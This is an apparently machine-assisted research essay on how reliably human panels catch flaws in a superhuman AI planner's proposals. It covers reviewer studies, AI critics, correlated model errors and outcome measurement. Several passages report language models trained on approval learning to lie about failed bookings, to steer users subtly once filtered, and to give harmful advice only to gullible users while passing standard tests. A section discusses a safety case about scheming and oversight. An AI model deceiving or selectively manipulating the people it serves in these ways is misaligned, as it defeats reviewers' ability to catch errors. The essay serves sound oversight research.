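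The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. The researchers could not rule out bad settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. If so, training a planner to satisfy much weaker reviewers may not make its plans checkable.

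### When training finds a way around the filter

Training a model to satisfy reviewers can teach it to hide failures. The arithmetic of repeated review leaves this out, because it assumes that removing obvious flaws does not change the subtle ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots in a simulation to win approval from users played by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed in a way the user could not see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

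The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Users would soon have discovered the lie about bookings, but the new tactic was harder to recognise. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in some of the other tasks.

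In one simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give such advice to those users and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An average detection rate could be similarly misleading if a planner's flaws appeared mainly in front of the reviewers least able to see them.

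Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model normally knows nothing about the particular rater and can use only weaknesses that raters share. A panel that reviewed the same planner for years would lose some of that protection, since the planner could learn what each member tends to miss. The experiment involved no real people, so it shows what training can produce but doesn't measure how often human reviewers would be fooled. Carroll, who helped lead this work, also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' reading and programming experiments. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that those experiments show how strong the effect is in normal training.

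Later work found the same conflict between approval and quality, though it did not measure whether people catch errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. In *RLHS* (2025), satisfaction rose during standard training while the real benefit to users fell sharply. The benefit rose when the feedback took account of simulated consequences of following the model's advice.

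*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports a more extreme example. In a side test, tuning a system to score well with an AI judge raised its score from 6.63 to 8.75 but reduced the share of its hypotheses that were true from 40% to 3%. The researchers do not rely on this test, which used a private dataset, and the judge mostly rewarded novelty.

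### Human studies since 2025

The two large human studies that followed measured what people preferred or believed, and neither asked them to find errors. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model on feedback from simulated audiences and then showed its product descriptions to real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The preference is modest, but it shows that the effects of training against simulated readers can carry over to human ones. That matters because developers usually train against a reward model instead of having people judge every output.

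*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive increased their effect on people's attitudes by 2.3 percentage points and slightly reduced the share of accurate claims, by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same chatbots on examples, without a reward model, made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. These results don't show whether the additional false claims were harder to spot.

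### How large the effect might be

The human evidence supports the prediction that errors become harder to catch when training rewards work that seems right and the source of the reward cannot tell whether the work is right. The programming result is the best support because the main criticism of the reading experiment does not apply to it, but it comes from ten students judging one small model.

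If reviewers' false alarm rates stayed constant, the increases in miss rate that Wen and colleagues measured would correspond to a fall in d′ of about 0.5 on programming and 0.6 on reading. The reviewers studied by Kaufman and Recchia had a d′ of only about 0.6, so a fall of that size would leave them little better than chance. However, simply subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already had some training on human ratings.

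There is also no good basis for predicting the effect of stronger training. Wen and colleagues tested people on each model only before and after training, so we cannot tell from their results whether the miss rate would have kept rising or levelled off. The faults in the reading experiment probably inflated its 24-point rise in the miss rate. A superhuman planner might find much more effective ways to win approval than a small model could, but it would also be much better at producing sound plans.

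That second possibility could outweigh a large rise in the miss rate. In the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, the share of wrong answers fell from about 51% to 28%. If the miss rate had still risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study, reviewers would have approved about 24 wrong answers for every 100 answers reviewed before training and 20 afterwards.

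## Whether higher stakes and accountability improve review

The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiments earned more for correct verdicts, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the models' training. But a panel whose decision will affect patients has a stronger motive than a small bonus. If people review more carefully when more depends on it, laboratory miss rates could overestimate how often such a panel would miss errors.

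Most laboratory participants earn little for being accurate, do not have to justify their verdicts, and know that a mistake will hurt nobody. Changing each of these conditions could have a different effect. A reward mainly encourages effort. Having to justify a verdict may do so too, but it also favours verdicts that are easy to defend. Fear of causing harm may only make people reject more plans, without improving their ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

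### Larger rewards for accuracy

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested rewards far larger than laboratories usually pay. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi short reasoning problems that people tend to get wrong. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each problem but hardly improved their answers. Answers clearly improved only on questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the share correct rose from 38% to about 48%. In one such question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and students had to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10, but the ball costs 5.

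Another problem is closer to plan review because it involves looking for evidence against a claim. Students see four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the students choose which cards to turn over to test this. Only the 8 and the brown card could show that the claim is false, but people often turn over the green one. About 19% of students chose correctly for the small bonus and 14% for the large one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data rule out an improvement of more than about 3 percentage points.

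Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a first impression but does not help them find the right way to look at a problem. If so, a large reward might lead the kidney panel to recheck the doses but not to doubt the blood marker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because the students could only think harder, while a motivated panel could also commission an analysis or consult someone else.

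None of these students had advice from an AI system. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people examine simulated X-rays of invented creatures for an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI model that was right about 28 of them. Participants in the low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. Those in the high-stakes group could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

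With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate overall. It also gave more wrong answers on the images the AI had got wrong. When the AI contradicted participants' correct first answers, the median participant kept the correct answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

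Taking longer also seemed to help only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds that a person would keep a correct answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the estimates imply almost no effect (an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson suggests that people under pressure who cannot verify their own judgement may defer to the AI.

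The experiment was small. Johnson changed the money, the accuracy target and the story together, so we can't tell which mattered. The stakes also may not have felt very different to the two groups, since the median participant in each gave the task the highest rating for importance.

The bonus in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues also made no detectable difference, but it rewarded participants for making GPT-3.5 at least 10 points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning it, not for catching errors. Nobody earned it. The second experiment's payment of $15 per correct answer is a better test. Freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers without the list of research points were 74% accurate in both waves, although only the later wave could earn the $15. But the researchers had also changed the instructions, and they had not assigned people to the waves at random.

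### Having to answer for a verdict

Much of the research on accountability uses automated aids far simpler than a language model. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone, but failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of 6 wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Even so, the aid improved overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

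Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people showed less of it when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students doing a simulated combat-identification task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

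The evidence from professionals is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to strengthen airline-style accountability for pilots in simulated flights, and this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

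In Skitka's experiment, participants could read the correct answer from a gauge in front of them. Accountability can plausibly make people check a gauge, but the kidney panel has no instrument that shows whether the blood marker tracks the disease.

The panel would also have to wait years to learn whether its verdict was right. Until then, others could judge only how it reached the verdict. In an experiment reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), having to justify how they reached their judgments did not make people more accurate. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial decisions, reports that accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate. A panel member would find it much easier to defend accepting a marker that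 has worked for other drugs, even if the kidney drug later failed, than to defend rejecting it because of a vague doubt.

### When flaws are rare

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners know that a miss could lead to deaths, but they still miss targets often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures are extremes, and without a comparison in which nothing was at stake, we can't tell how much the fear of harm helped.

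Part of the explanation is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues made this "prevalence effect" widely known in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In a simulated baggage search, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% or more.

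Most of this change comes from the criterion (c) rather than sensitivity (d′). People who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Lapses of attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the drop in detection after a correct task could be a mild form of the same problem.

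The effect may not occur in plan review, because it seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. The kidney panel would get no such feedback for years. But people appear to become reluctant because they learn from feedback that targets are rare, and reviewers could likewise learn from a planner's reputation for being right that flaws are rare.

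When flaws are rare, a larger share of the rejected plans are also sound. Suppose a panel detects 80% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 plans.

| Flawed plans among 1,000 | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The panel is equally skilled in both rows, but almost all of its objections in the second are mistaken. Few people would expect this. Enke and colleagues asked students how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer if 1% of women screened have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The correct answer is 7.8%. Only 11% of answers to this and a similar problem came within 5 percentage points of the correct one, and the $130 bonus did not help.

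A panel that rejected 99 sound plans for every 8 flawed ones would soon come under pressure to object less. If it raised its threshold for objecting until it rejected only 1% of sound plans, and its sensitivity stayed the same (d′ ≈ 2.12), its detection rate would fall from 80% to 42%. It would then wrongly reject about 10 plans instead of 99, but let through about 6 flawed plans instead of 2. That change would be reasonable unless approving a flawed plan did more than about 23 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, as it easily could with a drug that fails after years of use.

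This shift would not mean that the laboratory had understated the danger in the strict sense defined earlier, because the false alarm rate falls as well. But it would still mean that a miss rate measured with half the items flawed poorly predicts how many flawed plans a working panel would approve.

Attempts to counteract the prevalence effect have had limited success. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence mattered more than reward. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one raised detection. In that one, they inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. An organisation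 could similarly give the kidney panel an occasional batch of plans with known flaws, if it could produce flaws that resembled the planner's own.

### How people approve the work of AI agents

People who work with AI agents have to approve the agents' actions repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper and does not measure how often fatigued users approve mistakes.

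For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched the agents work. Many worked hard on drafting a plan with the agent, then treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. They also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, or skimmed it for anything that looked wrong. One developer said that checking every step was impossible at the speed the work required.

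Asking an agent for corrections creates more work, because it may change other parts of the code when it fixes a problem. Some developers therefore felt they had to review everything again after each fix. This gives a reviewer with a deadline a reason to let a doubtful detail pass.

These developers seemed to work more carefully when the consequences were greater. Some let agents run almost freely on prototypes but closely checked changes to important systems. One read and approved every line of code for such systems, partly because colleagues would rely on that developer to explain it in meetings. This is some evidence from real work that accountability increases effort.

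But effort did not make up for missing knowledge. Another developer released a feature written in a programming language they had learned only a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted not knowing the language well enough to judge. Others trusted the agent when it used a library they did not know. Reviewers of a superhuman planner would often lack the knowledge to judge its work too.

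Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on interviews, so they could not say how many mistakes these habits let through. The approval rate for plans from the programming tool HULA does not show this either.

Blame can also push reviewers towards approval. If the kidney panel rejects a sound programme, the company loses months and can blame the panel. If the panel approves the flawed one, the failure comes years later, when its members may have left and can point to everyone else who accepted the marker. Experiments that pay the same for every correct verdict leave out this imbalance.

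### Relying on ordinary workplace oversight

Google DeepMind relied on the strength of ordinary oversight in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. One premise was that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection. A scheming model under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not.

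Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind had listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence for the premise, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies, only a short paragraph asserting that companies have historically stopped nearly all employees from sabotaging them or taking them over. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy.

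Two companies with strong financial reasons to catch errors each let a single bad change get past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both errors got through without anyone hiding them.

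The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm, so the CrowdStrike case is the stronger example. Two famous failures don't show how often oversight fails, since nobody hears about the bad changes that reviewers stop. But they are enough to show that harm on this scale does not require exceptional stealth.

Even an excellent record of overseeing employees would be only partly relevant to overseeing a superhuman planner. Companies usually have other people who understand an employee's work well enough to check it, but the planner's reviewers could be as unqualified as the developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language.

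## How much expertise, time, tools and teams add

An organisation that doubts its reviewers can hire better ones, give them more time, equip them with AI tools or assign several people to each plan. Participants in single-session experiments usually worked alone, for minutes, on material outside their expertise. If these resources help a lot, laboratory miss rates greatly overstate how often a well-run panel would miss errors.

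### Professionals and amateurs on the same task

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated advanced programmers caught more defects than beginners, but both groups were tiny. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) offers a larger comparison. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. They had 35 minutes and typically spent about five seconds on an image. An AI system gave every board a quality score, and some workers also saw a heatmap marking suspected defects. The researchers gave the same task to people recruited online, some of whom had no AI help.

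| Reviewers | AI help | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | None | 53.6% | 8.8% | 1.4 |
| Online participants | Score | 66.4% | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| Online participants | Score and heatmap | 77.7% | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Factory workers | Score | 82.0% | 4.8% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% | 4.1 |

The false alarm rates follow from the study's accuracy figures. The d′ values are rough because they come from averages over many people.

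With the same help, the factory workers caught about 15 percentage points more defects than the online participants. Expertise may not explain the whole gap, since the groups also differed in pay and setting. The heatmap raised detection by about 11 points in both groups. The amateurs' results were therefore a good guide to how much the tool helped professionals, but not to how many defects professionals would miss.

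Expertise gave less protection against AI errors in the same team's experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They caught 90% of the lesions, compared with 71% for the AI alone, but they reported lesions in 32% of the clear X-rays when shown only the AI's score and 23% when shown a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, they overruled it 58% of the time with the score alone and 51% with the heatmap. The online amateurs inspecting circuit boards had overruled wrong scores 66% of the time with the score alone and 79% with the heatmap. These overruling rates are uncertain because the AI misjudged only five images in each task.

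One likely reason for the difference is that everyone who inspected the boards could compare them with a picture of a faultless one. Healthy chests and good plans both vary too much for a single reference to work, so the kidney panel would have no correct programme to compare with the planner's.

### Hours instead of minutes

GPQA, a 2023 test, has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be very hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. If both groups guessed whenever they did not know, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and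 the experts about 53%.

The people who researched questions for Recchia and colleagues without seeing the model's answers did much better, averaging 73% on two-choice questions. Extra time seems to help most when a reviewer can look up the answer, which would often not be possible for a superhuman planner's new claims. But GPQA measures how well people answer questions, and people may find it easier to check an answer that comes with an argument.

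When GPQA came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest 198 questions. Later models have done far better, so skilled non-experts who review a current model's answers face a much larger capability gap than they did then.

The work of journal reviewers is closer to plan review, and they take longer over it. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers respectively, or 29–33%. They spent just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

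That is about ten times as long as the programmers spent on the defects they resolved, yet the reviewers' detection rate was lower than the programmers' 39%. The material and the errors were too different for this comparison to show that time is useless. Researchers could measure what time adds by giving similar reviewers different amounts of time on the same papers, which Schroter and colleagues did not do.

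A low chance of detecting each error matters less when a paper has many errors. A reviewer who caught each of nine errors 29% of the time, independently, would find at least one in about 95% of papers, and one may be enough to justify rejection. The kidney programme has only one serious flaw, so a reviewer who misses it has no other serious flaw to find.

The reviewers also differed widely in how many major errors they found in the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9 according to *Keep calm and carry on*. If they had all been equally likely to catch any given error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of no more than about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much more skilled or thorough than others, so an organisation might gain a good deal by identifying them.

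Training reviewers seems less promising. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, neither a workshop nor a self-taught course made much difference. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded in a later review that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

### What AI critics added in 2024

Few plans allow a computer-checked proof. For the rest, the most promising tool is an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained to criticise short pieces of code written by ChatGPT.

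The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code, yet they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented or trivial complaints.

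Contractors made the planted bugs by editing ChatGPT's code, and were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers in which a human rater had already noticed a clear problem, so they were easier to spot and less severe than the planted ones. Neither set contained natural bugs that everyone had missed, the kind that would get past a panel. One version of CriticGPT learned from training on planted bugs to overlook types of error that were rare among them.

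Another test looked more directly at errors that people miss. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it still found real problems that a human rater had overlooked.

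Criticisms from an early GPT-4-sized model did not significantly help contractors on a harder task. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem to get suitable pairs, but the model wrote only one review of each solution. They suspected that the criticisms didn't help because less computation went into them than into finding the solutions.

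A planner that searched through thousands of plans could outmatch a critic that read only the chosen plan. An organisation could respond by spending more on the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not test this in any depth.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-assisted fact checking at Google DeepMind. People judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

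The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. Individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time in this round, and seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised that to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and showed no significant gain overall. For the kidney panel, this suggests asking an AI critic for the trial data on the blood marker before asking whether the marker is sound.

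When people with the quotations voted on the 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, better than either alone. But this arrangement depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. The reported figures imply that it made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was high and which people therefore would not have reviewed. A panel that examined only a planner's low-confidence steps would likewise never see the errors in its high-confidence ones.

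The quotations stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, so practice seemed to have added about as much as the best tool, though better raters may also have been more likely to return. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were 70.0% accurate, which was worse than unaided raters. Tests on newcomers may therefore overstate how much a tool would help an experienced panel.

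### When five reviewers are little better than two

Five people who each catch 39% of flaws, the rate in the programming study, could together catch nearly all of them or little more than half, depending on whether they miss the same ones.

Suppose a panel sends back any plan to which at least one member objects. If n members each catch a share p of flaws, and their misses are independent, then

panel's detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

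Five members would catch 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. But suppose that only 60% of flaws are within human reach, that each member catches 65% of those, and that the rest are invisible to everyone. Each member still catches 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of all flaws, but now

panel's detection rate = 0.60 × (1 − 0.35ⁿ).

| Reviewers | Independent misses | 40% of flaws invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
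| 2 | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 92% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from individual detection rates alone, but they could by having two people review the same material. The second person would catch 39% of the flaws the first caught if misses were independent, and 65% if some flaws were invisible. In the second case, the correlation between reviewers' misses would be about 0.43, slightly above the 0.39 that Kohli found among AI judges.

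The correlation between pairs of reviewers does not by itself determine how many flaws a team catches. If flaws ranged smoothly from easy to hard instead of being either visible or invisible, the same correlation could allow five reviewers to catch about 68% and ten about 77%, so extra reviewers would keep helping, though slowly.

Extra reviewers would also add false alarms. If each member of a panel of five independently objected to 2.5% of sound plans, the panel would reject about 12% of them. If members also missed flaws independently, d′ would still rise from about 1.7 for one reviewer to 2.6 for the panel. But if 40% of flaws were invisible to every member, d′ would fall to about 1.4, because the panel would accumulate false alarms faster than detections. Members could avoid some false alarms by checking one another's objections.

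The fact-checking data from Jain and colleagues suggest that real reviewers' errors are far from independent. In the last round, individual raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time, but the actual majority vote, with an average of 3.6 raters per sentence, was right 85.8% of the time. The first round shows the same pattern. A majority of five independent raters would have been right about 90% of the time, while the study reports the majority vote's accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, so the raters may have been somewhat more independent than these figures suggest.

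A panel can gain more from a member who sees different flaws than from another member like the rest. In the example with invisible flaws, a sixth member like the others would raise detection by only 0.2 percentage points. A statistician who could see half of the flaws invisible to everyone else, and caught 65% of those, would raise it by 13 points. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* provides some evidence for this, reporting that adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts in two trials at one journal. But some flaws in a superhuman planner's plans may be invisible to every human specialist.

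### AI reviewers that resemble the planner

An AI critic could help catch flaws that are invisible to people if its blind spots differed from the planner's. Suppose it caught 80% of those flaws and the panel always accepted its correct findings. A panel of five would then catch about 92% of all flaws instead of 60%. If the critic caught only 20% of the invisible flaws, the panel would catch about 68% of all flaws.

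A planner would normally correct any flaw it recognised, so the flaws left in its plans are ones that a critic built on the same model also tends to overlook.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of four-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When one model graded others by its own answers, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A critic weaker than a superhuman planner could therefore miss the planner's errors and object to its best ideas.

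Changing the type of AI judge may not prevent correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge and finds that their errors were correlated, even for each vendor's more expensive version. Gorbett and colleagues, who had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims, note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, as a critic of plans would.

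Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. With an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. The planner and its critic would therefore pass the test if both wrongly and consistently judged that the blood marker tracks the disease.

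### From short items to long plans

None of the studies cited here measured these gains on a long plan. Researchers measured the benefit of AI tools on images, single sentences and short pieces of code, and that of majority votes on sentences. They measured the professionals' advantage over amateurs on circuit boards. In studies using journal papers, which were longer, researchers found that training helped little but adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts.

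Any estimate of how much a panel gains from having weeks instead of hours, or from discussion among specialists, is still an assumption. Discussion could make more flaws detectable if members pooled what they knew. It could also persuade the one member with doubts to drop them, which would make the panel's misses more correlated.

Longer plans also leave more room for flaws in how the parts fit together. For example, a dose may be safe for most people and the choice of patients may be reasonable, but that dose may be dangerous for those patients. A ten-page paper has 45 pairs of pages that could conflict, while a 300-page plan has 44,850. Reviewers don't have to compare every pair, but they have to know which ones matter. AI critics might help, but McAleese and colleagues did not test them on bugs spread across many lines of a program, and they caution that such bugs may be hard to locate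 or explain.

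## How to score review when a plan's quality shows only after execution

Most of the experiments on people described so far had an answer key, but the kidney panel's verdict has none. If the panel approves the programme, its results will take years to appear and will depend partly on luck. If the panel rejects it, nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

### Luck and missing outcomes

Luck alone can make an excellent reviewer look mediocre. Suppose half of all plans are sound and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest are flawed and succeed 30% of the time. A perfect reviewer rejects every flawed plan and no sound one. If researchers carried out all the plans anyway and judged each one only by whether it succeeded, this reviewer would appear to catch 78% of bad plans and reject 27% of good ones, for a d′ of about 1.4.

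Rejecting plans also creates the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with an example from lending. A company wanted to know whether a machine learning system could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had granted a loan that the system would have refused, the company could check repayment records to see who was right. But it had no such records for loans that the system would have granted and an officer had refused. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in medical diagnosis, hiring and child welfare.

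In plan review, neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate can be calculated without knowing how the rejected plans would have turned out. Suppose a panel approves 700 of 1,000 plans, and 70 of those turn out to be flawed. The panel's miss rate depends on how many of the 300 rejected plans were also flawed. If all of them were, the panel missed 70 of 370 flawed plans, or 19%. If none were, it missed every flawed plan and rejected 300 sound ones.

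To fill the gap, analysts might assume that rejected plans would have turned out like similar approved ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections of this kind often fail. If a panel always rejects a certain type of plan, analysts have no approved plans of that type for comparison. The panel may also have acted on unrecorded information, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses.

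Comparing two panels is easier than measuring one. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign each case to one of two procedures. Suppose another 1,000 plans are randomly assigned to a panel with an AI critic, and the panel approves 650, including 40 flawed ones. Both batches should contain about the same number of flawed plans, so the second panel catches about 30 more. It also approves 610 sound plans, compared with the first panel's 630, so it wrongly rejects about 20 more. An organisation could use these figures to decide whether the critic is worth having, although it still wouldn't know either panel's miss rate.

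### Trying out rejected plans

The direct remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected plans. If the first panel's organisation carried out 30 of the 300 and found 12 flawed, it could estimate that about 120 of the 300 were flawed. The miss rate would then be about 37% (70 of 190 flawed plans) and the false alarm rate about 22% (180 of 810 sound plans). The sample has to be random because people choosing which rejected plans to try would tend to pick the promising ones.

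This solves the statistical problem only for plans that are safe to try. The panel may have rejected some plans because they could kill patients, and nobody should carry those out to test the panel. Suppose 100 of the 300 rejected plans are too dangerous to try, and sampling suggests that 80 of the other 200 were flawed. The miss rate could be anywhere from 28% to 47%, depending on how many of the dangerous plans were flawed. An organisation would not learn how often its panel is right to reject a plan as dangerous, which is where its judgement matters most.

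A smaller trial can help, but it tests a different plan. Giving the kidney drug to 50 people for a month would not show whether it slows the disease over five years.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Ideas for getting better answers from language models are generally safe to try, so researchers can carry out the bad ones too. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with ideas that experts had scored in an earlier study. Human researchers had written some, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others.

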